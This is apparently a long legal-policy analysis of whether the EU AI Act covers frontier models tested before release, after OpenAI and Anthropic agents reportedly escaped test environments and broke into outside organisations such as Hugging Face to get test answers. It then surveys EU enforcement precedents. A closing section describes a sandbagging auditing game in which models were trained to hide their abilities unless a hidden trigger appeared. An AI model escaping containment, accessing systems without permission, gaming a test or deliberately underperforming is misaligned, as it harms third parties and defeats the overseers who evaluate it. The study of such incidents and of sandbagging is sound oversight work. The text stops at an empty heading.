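OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. If the Commission opens proceedings against the companies, they have an obvious defence, because the AI Act generally does not apply to tests of a model that is not yet on the EU market. Whether the defence works depends on which models they were testing and on how the EU courts interpret several provisions that are hard to reconcile.

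### The incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

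*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that more than 700 agents had escaped its controls. On 1 October, the company said it had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Faisal names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models with unintended internet access. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a similar test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

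The Commission counts both loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks the Act covers, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute over the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore about whether the Act's duties already applied to the companies' models during the tests.

### The case against reach

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is on the market or in service. The research exception in Article 3(63) has much the same effect, because a model that falls under it is not legally a general-purpose AI model and so does not trigger the duties. Under Recital 97, the duties should apply "once" a model is on the market.

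Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also considers it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes his comments in its summary of the Euronews report.

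He is surely right, because both concepts require someone to supply something, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He compared the problem to one under the EU's Product Liability Directive, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's consent. With AI, he said, this raises the question of whether regulators should also examine what the company did to prevent this.

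Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the tests in which the agents attacked real companies do not appear to qualify as such testing. Article 3(57) defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a simulated environment, and Anthropic's models had real internet access only by mistake.

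The argument that the powers do not reach models still inside the laboratory is strongest when the Commission wants to impose a fine, because penalties need a clear basis in law. A company that read Article 2(8) before running a test could reasonably conclude that the Act did not apply. But the Commission published a different reading in 2025, so the company would find it harder to claim that the Commission's view was a surprise.

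### The case for reach

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison has little support in the text, though it is easy to understand. Article 2(8) bases the exclusion on whether the model is on the market or in service, and does not mention the damage a test causes. The theory also fits Anthropic's incidents less well, because those models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

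Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission a better argument that its powers reach models before release. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If everything before release were outside the Act, the word "development" would have very little effect. Recital 114 calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market and for safety measures throughout its lifecycle. The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can arise before a training run starts.

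The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, gives the duties to notify, document and assess risks as examples of obligations that concern the development phase. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. In September 2026, the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply from the start of that run until the model is retired.

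This statement is broader than what the unnamed official told Euronews. The two are compatible if the Commission believes the duties apply during testing but intends to enforce them only after something has gone wrong. A company would be unwise to rely on that restraint, since the only evidence for it is an anonymous quote.

Bloomberg's sources also seem to have Article 55 in mind. Stanciuc reports their view that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the infringement would be the decision to run powerful models without their usual filters in an environment that could not contain them. The escape would only be evidence of the infringement, which would have occurred even if the agents had stayed inside.

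A company can reply that Article 55 binds only "providers", and that a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. The word "development" would then mean that the provider of a released model must also deal with the risks that arose while it was developing the model. This reading seems better to me because it gives effect to both Article 55 and Article 2(8). The AI Office would still have considerable power, because once a model is on the market, the Office can examine how the company tested it before release.

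The 2025 answers also refer only to the development of models "intended for" the market, so they do not state that the duties cover a model a company never meant to release.

#### The code of practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice, which is clearer than the Act about the period before release. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, to reassess them after a serious incident, and to continue developing a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies keep these promises.

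This would be a practical place to start, because the two companies can hardly deny that they agreed to manage risks during development. But the code cannot extend the Act's scope, so the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55 itself.

### Models that companies use themselves

AI companies often use a new model in their own work for weeks or months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that the most capable internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. Arnold and Llerena think the gap may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

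In a commentary last updated in May 2026, Pistillo argues that the Act covers much of this use. Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. Staff can do little with a model until it is part of a system with tools and permissions, so most internal use would qualify. For example, if an American developer gave its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on an unreleased model, the model would legally be on the EU market.

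Recital 97 makes an exception for some purely internal uses. According to the Commission's answers, that exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which matter most here.

Pistillo's argument is weakest in its heavy reliance on a recital. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting *systems* into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them, and Pistillo himself cites that case law when he rejects a broad reading of another recital. The Commission's guidelines support him by listing a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market, but they are not binding either.

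The Act may also not reach a model that only employees in California can use, because the company is probably not supplying it for use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply under Article 2(1)(c) if staff in the EU use its output, but that provision covers AI systems and does not mention models.

#### Scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define this purpose, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance per year.

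By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to be deceptive so that they can study deception, but not a model that helps a company train its next product. Pistillo acknowledges that size is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is used for scientific research. The exemption would do little to help OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a commercial model.

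#### Where testing ends

Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment probably fall outside the Act under Article 2(8). The Act would therefore not cover a security test of a new model, but it could apply a week later if the same model started writing code for the company's staff.

The line between testing a model and using it internally will be hard to draw. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of releasing several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff during late-stage training, for "provisional internal use and evaluation". If one of those versions had caused an incident, Anthropic could accurately have called the episode a test, and the AI Office could just as accurately have called it internal use.

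### What the answer means for the AI Office's powers

At least one of the models involved had probably been released already, although much of the public argument treats them all as unreleased. Arnold and Llerena describe only OpenAI's second model as unreleased, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 by the beginning of June, but the test may have taken place before then. The Commission has not said which versions were on the EU market at the time.

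The table shows what the Office could probably do if the courts adopted the narrower reading of Article 55, under which a model's release triggers the duties.

| Situation | Request for information | Evaluation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model that the company tests or uses internally | Yes | Yes | Stops supply in the EU, but not internal use elsewhere |
| A test version of a model that the company later releases | Yes, after release, including records of earlier tests | Yes, after release, including old versions if they still exist | Applies to the released model, too late to affect the test |
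| A model that the company never releases | Only if the answers help to assess another model | Probably not | There is nothing to withdraw |

The Commission's strongest case against OpenAI would concern GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a model is on the market, tests of it no longer take place "prior to" its release. Switching off the filters does not make it a different model, since both versions come from the same pre-training run. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model did most of the damage. The AI Office would then need to find out which model did what, and a request for information is a good way to do so.

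The requests should still be valid even if Scannell is right about testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and a company is likely to use much the same containment and risk procedures for its released and unreleased models. The Office can therefore argue that it needs to know about the tests to assess the released models. A company with no model on the EU market could refuse to answer.

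The dispute matters more for evaluations. On the narrower reading, the Office could not demand access to OpenAI's unreleased model, even though that model may be the more dangerous of the two. On the Commission's broader reading, the Office could ask for access during training, then request better containment if the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern. Pandit mentioned restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

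Withdrawal would do little on either reading, because taking a model off the EU market does not stop the company from running it in a laboratory in San Francisco. Pandit also noted that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another.

#### Incident reports

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable. For example, if only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

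OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face. But Soares, citing Euractiv, writes that Brussels has admitted OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. If the Commission considers that report mandatory, it is already applying Article 55 to at least some tests.

Companies have little reason to wait for a court before they report. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If companies don't report, the Office learns about incidents from victims or the press, if at all. Members of the scientific panel have told the Commission that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

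#### Fines for July

Even if the Act covers the tests, the July incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, and it is unsettled whether it can fine a company for conduct in the first year. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's containment or risk assessment was still inadequate in August.

### What could settle the question

New guidelines would be the quickest solution. In its 2025 answers, the Commission promised further clarification on the development phase. It could use the guidelines to state whether it thinks the duties cover models that a company does not intend to release, and when a test becomes internal use. Companies would then know what to expect from the AI Office, although the courts could still disagree with the Commission's view.

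A court ruling would be authoritative but slow. The clearest test would be a decision demanding access to an unreleased model, since the company could challenge it immediately and the judges could hardly avoid deciding whether the powers cover such models. A challenge to a fine might not settle this, because if the Commission based the fine on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the court could uphold it without ruling on unreleased models.

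The legislature could also amend the Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and Pistillo contrasts this with the Act's silence. A similar sentence in Article 2 or Article 55 would remove most of the doubt. But a Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. If the Commission now proposed an amendment, OpenAI and Anthropic could cite the proposal as evidence that the current Act does not cover their tests. The amendment would apply only to future conduct, so it could not help a case about July 2026.

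## How similar European powers have worked

No case under the AI Act's rules on models has concluded, so the best evidence on how one might proceed comes from enforcement of older European laws. The Commission enforces EU competition law and, for the largest platforms, the Digital Services Act. Italy's data protection authority has restricted several AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. None of these cases included an official evaluation of a frontier model, so they help little in estimating how long one would take.

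The older laws also give the authorities stronger tools than the AI Office has over models:

| | AI Act (models) | Digital Services Act | EU competition law | Data protection law (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 3% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Power to enter premises | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily penalties | Not usable | Yes | Yes | Depends on national law |

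### Platform cases under the Digital Services Act

#### The fine against X

The Commission sent X, Elon Musk's social media platform, a first request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 and issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. Euronews' *How has the Digital Services Act been enforced one year on* (2024) called the X case the most advanced of the pending investigations, but the decision came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings. On 5 December 2025, 718 days after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, 2025).

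SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. X sold its blue "verified" tick to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. Its advertisement archive was not transparent enough, and X did not give researchers proper access to public data. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the blue tick and 90 to present a plan for the other two problems.

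An official could have found much of the evidence for these breaches by browsing X and paying for a blue tick. After the fine, the Commission continued to investigate illegal content and the manipulation of information, where it has to judge whether X manages risks well enough. The AI Act has a similar mix of duties. A missing training summary is about as easy to prove as a misleading blue tick, while proving that a provider contained a model poorly during tests is much closer to the part of the X case that took longer.

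The amount is still in dispute. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reported that Musk, X.AI Holdings and two other X companies had challenged the fine in three actions, which the General Court registered on 16 February 2026. X.AI Holdings owned both X and the AI developer xAI, so the judges may have to decide how far responsibility for a breach extends within a corporate group. Their answer could also help settle whose turnover counts under Article 101 of the AI Act.

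On 24 September, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in court, accusing the Commission of trying to reach American companies that are not present or operating in its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The case was still pending then, and a spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend the fine. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so the Commission should expect similar resistance if it fines either of them, though the AI Act expressly applies to providers based outside the EU.

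#### TikTok Lite

TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of its app, in France and Spain in April 2024. Users could earn points by watching and liking videos and exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed before the launch whether the rewards would encourage addictive use, especially by children.

The Commission asked TikTok for information about the TikTok Lite rewards programme on 17 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted commitments from TikTok concerning investigation into TikTok Lite Rewards*. Five days later, it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards by an interim order. TikTok voluntarily suspended them right afterwards, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024). On 5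 August, the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The case took 105 days, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme* (2024).

The TikTok case is probably the closest precedent for a case under Article 55 of the AI Act, since the alleged breach was releasing something without assessing its risks. The Commission got what it wanted without finishing its investigation or paying for a court case. TikTok had little reason to appeal because it had offered the commitments itself.

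But TikTok gave up very little. The rewards were new, ran in only two countries and were easy to separate from the rest of the business. The Commission has moved far more slowly on the addictive design of TikTok's main app, opening its case in February 2024 and issuing preliminary findings on that design only in February 2026. A provider might drop a risky new function of its model as quickly as TikTok dropped the rewards, but it would surely fight harder to keep the model itself.

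The commitments were also easier to enforce than a model provider's would be. Under the Digital Services Act, breaking them is itself a breach of the law and can lead to a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such rule for model providers.

#### The same duty, with and without a fine

On the day it fined X, the Commission also closed a case about TikTok's own advertisement archive by accepting commitments from the company. The case had been open for 655 days, since 19 February 2024. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok had between two and 12 months to carry them out, depending on the commitment.

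Both companies had allegedly failed to keep a proper public archive of advertisements. The two cases took nearly the same time, but TikTok negotiated commitments and paid no fine. Commitments therefore do not always make a case quick. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping platform, settled only part of its case. The case opened on 14 March 2024 and led to binding commitments on 18 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings against AliExpress on the unresolved points.

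A model provider could not use binding commitments to settle a dispute over a missing training summary, because such commitments can only concern systemic risks.

#### How many requests lead to a case

The Commission sent about 100 requests for information to the largest platforms during its 2024 reporting period and opened nine formal proceedings, according to Euronews (2025). Most requests led to no public case, at least in the same period. One company can receive several requests, so these figures don't give the share of companies that faced proceedings. If the AI Office works similarly, only a few of the 30 or so companies that received its first requests will hear much more about them.

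By July 2025, the Commission had opened 14 proceedings against ten platforms, according to Euronews' *The EU's growing list of online platforms under investigation* (2025). That November, DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) noted that there had still been no sanctions. It attributed the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and also discussed the role of geopolitics. Complexity and geopolitics matter at least as much for the AI Act, whose rules for models are newer and whose best-known targets are American.

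### Interim orders in competition cases

Competition law allows the Commission to impose interim measures if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission has imposed them only twice under the regulation in force since 2004.

#### Broadcom

Broadcom sells chips for television set-top boxes and modems. The Commission suspected it of shutting out rivals, partly by giving advantages to customers that bought only or almost only from Broadcom. On 26 June 2019, the Commission both opened an investigation and sent a statement of objections, the competition-law equivalent of preliminary findings, according to a Commission text on the Dutch website 1848.

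The Commission imposed interim measures on 16 October, 112 days later. Broadcom had 30 days to stop applying the contract clauses and inform its customers, according to Telecompaper's *Broadcom told to change sales practices after EU finds competition violations* (2019). The order could last up to three years, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU ban imposed on some Broadcom contract clauses*. The Commission ended the case sooner, in October 2020, by accepting commitments from Broadcom.

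#### Meta and rival AI assistants

The second order concerned AI products. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning competing AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, leaving only its own assistant. The Commission opened an investigation in December and told Meta on 9 February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026).

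Meta let its rivals back onto WhatsApp on 4 March, but for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban and had to send a supplementary statement of objections in April. On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order came six months after the investigation opened and almost eight months after Meta announced the policy.

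The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, admitted in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the Commission does not use this power often, but said it would do so again in similar circumstances. Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May say the company appealed to the General Court in August.

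A provider of a dangerous model could gain time as Meta did in March. If the Commission announced that it would stop the model's supply, the provider could install a better filter, and the Commission would have to check whether the filter was good enough before going ahead.

#### How fast an interim order can be

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation uses a similar prima facie test for models. But each competition order required a company to deal with its customers or rivals on fairer terms, and neither took a product off the market. Ribera could say that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. A company ordered to stop supplying its newest model has much more to lose, so the Commission would need a stronger justification.

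A 112-day process would also be too slow to stop a provider from publishing a model's weights at the end of the week. The Commission would have to use the exception for urgent cases, which lets it issue an order before hearing the provider. In both competition cases, it set out its objections and let the company reply before issuing the order, so neither case shows how EU judges would treat an order issued without a prior hearing.

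EU courts can quickly suspend such an order. In 2001, the Commission issued an interim order against IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales in Germany, requiring it to let competitors license its system for dividing up the market. An EU court suspended the order within months. The Commission then imposed no interim measures in competition cases for 18 years.

### Where courts limit requests for information

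Courts have ruled for decades on the limits of requests for information in competition cases, and they would probably start from those judgments if a provider challenged a request under Article 91.

#### Questions that amount to a confession

In 1987, the Commission ordered Orkem, a French chemicals company that it suspected of fixing the prices of plastics, to answer questions. Orkem argued that nobody should have to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force the company to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission must prove it.

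The Court therefore upheld questions about meetings between producers, such as when they took place and who attended. It annulled a question about any "concerted measure" to support price increases, because Orkem could hardly answer it without admitting it had taken part in a cartel.

For the incidents of summer 2026, the AI Office could ask OpenAI when its agents left the test environment, which filters were off and who had approved the test. It could also demand the logs. It probably could not make the company explain why its risk assessment had been inadequate. The November question about how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their safety practices seems acceptable, because a company can describe a change without admitting that the old practice was illegal.

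The protection against self-incrimination applies only when a company has to answer. A provider that treats an Article 91 letter as voluntary can decline to answer a question, but will find it hard to argue later that the Commission forced it to confess.

#### Reasons that are too vague

In March 2011, the Commission sent a very long questionnaire to HeidelbergCement, a German cement producer. It had begun inspections in the industry more than two years earlier and had already sent several requests. Yet the decision containing the questionnaire described the suspected infringement only in general terms and did not make clear which products and countries it concerned.

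The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision in *HeidelbergCement* (2016), after the General Court had upheld it. The judges accepted that the Commission can give fairly general reasons at the start of an investigation, when it may know little, but by 2011 it had enough information to be more precise. A company needs proper reasons to check whether the questions are necessary and to prepare its defence.

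The AI Office must likewise state the purpose of a request. Because its first letters, in August 2026, came early, a court would probably have accepted a fairly broad purpose, such as checking how a provider protects its models. The Office should be more specific in later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have already given it documents and answers about particular incidents.

The judgment came almost five years after the questionnaire, and the Commission had already closed the cement investigation in 2015 without finding an infringement. The ruling set a principle that other companies can use, but HeidelbergCement had answered the questions long before.

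#### Searching a company's emails from a distance

On 4 May 2020, the Commission ordered Meta, then called Facebook, to hand over every internal document that three managers had handled and that contained certain search terms. The terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", which are so common that they were bound to match many irrelevant and private messages. The Commission threatened a daily fine of €8 million, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023).

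Meta went to court and had an early, partial success. The judge responsible for urgent applications intervened in October 2020, and the Commission amended its decisions in December. Meta still had to produce documents with sensitive personal data, but under the new procedure a virtual data room restricted who could see them.

Meta lost the main case on 24 May 2023. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023) reports that Meta had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary. The judges required a link between the request and the suspected infringement, which exists if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it establish the infringement, according to lecture slides by Alessi (2026). vLex's *EU General Court Rules On Protection Of Private Data In Competition Investigations*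 describes the judgment as the EU courts' first ruling on a request based on digital search terms.

Meta appealed, and on 26 February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it dismiss the appeals. In his view, the number of irrelevant documents does not by itself make a request unlawful, and the Commission need not justify each document individually (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who were only then beginning to deliberate, almost six years after the original decisions.

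This may be the most useful of the three cases for the AI Office. Article 91 uses a similar necessity test for additional information, so the Office could try to obtain every message in which a company's containment team used words such as "escape" or "sandbox". If the courts allowed this, it would partly make up for the lack of inspections, although the Office would have to trust the company to run the search properly.

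A provider would have one new argument against a broad request. In competition cases, the court can compare a request with a suspected infringement. The AI Office may send a request without any suspicion, to check compliance, and a search through years of private messages is much harder to justify on that basis. Forty safety staff would also struggle to review the documents such a search produced. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019, according to Reuters' *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*.

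#### The wrong kind of legal act

EU courts also check whether the Commission used the right legal instrument. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay an annual fee for their own supervision. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, but the court ruled that it should have done so in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the Council can block.

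The judges left the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. Even so, the ruling gives the Commission reason to worry about its power to impose interim measures on model providers, which comes from an implementing regulation with a doubtful legal basis. The judges rejected a counting method because it was in the wrong type of legal act, and courts may well be stricter about a power to stop the sale of a product.

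### Two Italian orders against chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further than the Commission by restricting AI chatbots already in use. Its orders concerned personal data, so it did not have to test the underlying models. The orders show how providers react when they may suddenly lose a national market.

#### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It did not hear from the company before issuing the order. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy.

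In mid-April, the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, after 29 days. OpenAI had published more information about its use of personal data, given people a form to object to the use of their data for training, and made Italian users confirm their age. None of these changes required OpenAI to retrain the model, so a provider that had to remove a dangerous ability under Article 93 of the AI Act might need much longer.

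The Garante had less success with its fine. It fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced the decision in December, saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only fine of its kind in Europe.

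The court found that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante began investigating, but it set one up in Ireland before the Garante fined it.

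An advantage of the AI Act is that the Commission alone enforces the rules on models throughout the EU, so a provider could not escape the AI Office by moving to Dublin. The Garante's order still led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, but after three years the Garante had collected nothing from its fine.

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable chatbot. On 28 January, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the companies behind it what personal data they collected and whether they used that data for training. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

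OpenAI had negotiated its return within weeks, whereas DeepSeek disputed that it needed to negotiate at all. DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition and consumer authority, which had closed a case about missing warnings that answers could be false by early January 2026, after DeepSeek offered commitments. DeepSeek may have responded differently because the two authorities threatened to take away different things, or because it had come to care more about European customers.

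The AI Act's duty to appoint an EU representative partly solves this problem, because it normally gives the AI Office somebody to write to. But the Garante could do nothing through DeepSeek about copies of the R1 model that other people ran, and a withdrawal under Article 93 would have the same limit. DeepSeek had published the model's weights on 20 January, ten days before the order, so anyone in Italy could run a copy without sending data to China.

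### How long a case against a model provider might take

The cases give a wide range of elapsed times:

| Case | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Order to return of the service | 29 |
| TikTok Lite | Opening to binding commitments | 105 |
| Broadcom | Opening to interim measures | 112 |
| AliExpress | Opening to binding commitments | 461 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Order to fine | 583 |
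| TikTok's advertisements | Opening to binding commitments | 655 |
| X | Opening to fine | 718 |
| Meta's documents | Request to General Court judgment | 1,115 |

These figures probably make enforcement look faster than it is. The authorities chose which companies to pursue, and the table leaves out long investigations that have not produced a result. The cases also fall under different laws, so an average would mean little.

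The X case is the best comparison for a contested fine, because there too the Commission was using a new law for the first time against a company that resisted. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic around New Year, as Bloomberg's sources expect, and took as long as it did with X, it would impose a fine in December 2028. The fine would come in October 2028 if it took as long after the AI Office's first requests, in August 2026, as X's fine took after the first request to X.

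The Commission could be quicker if the facts are not in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents themselves, so much of the argument may be about whether the Act applies to tests. But a small staff could slow the Commission down. The AI Office has about 40 safety staff in total, fewer than the 51 people Euronews reports the Commission hired for the Digital Services Act in 2024 alone. An evaluation would add more time.

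A company that went to court could then expect to wait years for a first judgment. If its case took as long as Meta's case on search terms, the General Court would rule at the end of 2031, and either side could still appeal. To address a risk within weeks, the Commission would have to rely on an interim order or on the provider changing the model voluntarily, as TikTok did with its rewards.

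## What experiments show about the access evaluators need

No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known, so the kinds of access the AI Office will need cannot yet be judged from practice. Researchers have studied this experimentally, usually by planting a flaw in a model and testing whether auditors with different kinds of access can find it.

The debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argued that auditors miss too much if they can only send prompts and read the answers. A language model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try. Access to the weights would let them examine the model much more closely, and the company's code, data and internal test results would help them decide where to look. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead called query access the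 necessary minimum and pointed out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", by Casper and colleagues, mostly reviewed existing methods. Later experiments have compared those methods directly, and the results favour deep access less clearly than the title suggests.

### Models that hide what they can do

The best evidence for giving evaluators more than query access concerns sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. One team prepared five models, two of which imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. For one of them, Oak, the trigger was whether the description of its tools was indented by two or four spaces. The other three models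 were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors.

A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. It had the models' weights from the start and could measure internal signals of deception, but could not train the models in the first phase. In the second phase, it could train them on up to 16 correct answers to a test and see whether their scores jumped.

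| Model | What it did | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its abilities on many tests | Honest (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Hid its hacking ability | Sandbagging (right) | Not proven (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | Sandbagging (wrong) | Not proven (right) |
| Baobab | Honest | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

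The auditors therefore judged one model correctly without training and two with it. Even that improvement overstates their progress, because they ended up with 49% suspicion of both Oak and Maple, which counted as wrong for one and right for the other. In the first phase, they had declared Cedar the only model fit for release.

The analysis after the game was more encouraging, because training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. But to find out how dangerous a model could become, an evaluator only needs to bring out its abilities and measure them.

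This is a good reason for the Commission to demand access that allows training, but a weaker reason to demand a copy of the weights, because a company can let evaluators train the model on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues call a broader version of this "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

Taylor and colleagues stress that they had only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of auditors. They also directly trained models to underperform. A model that had learned by itself to hide its abilities might be harder to catch, or it might be easier to catch if it discussed its plan in its written reasoning.

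### Hidden habits and biases

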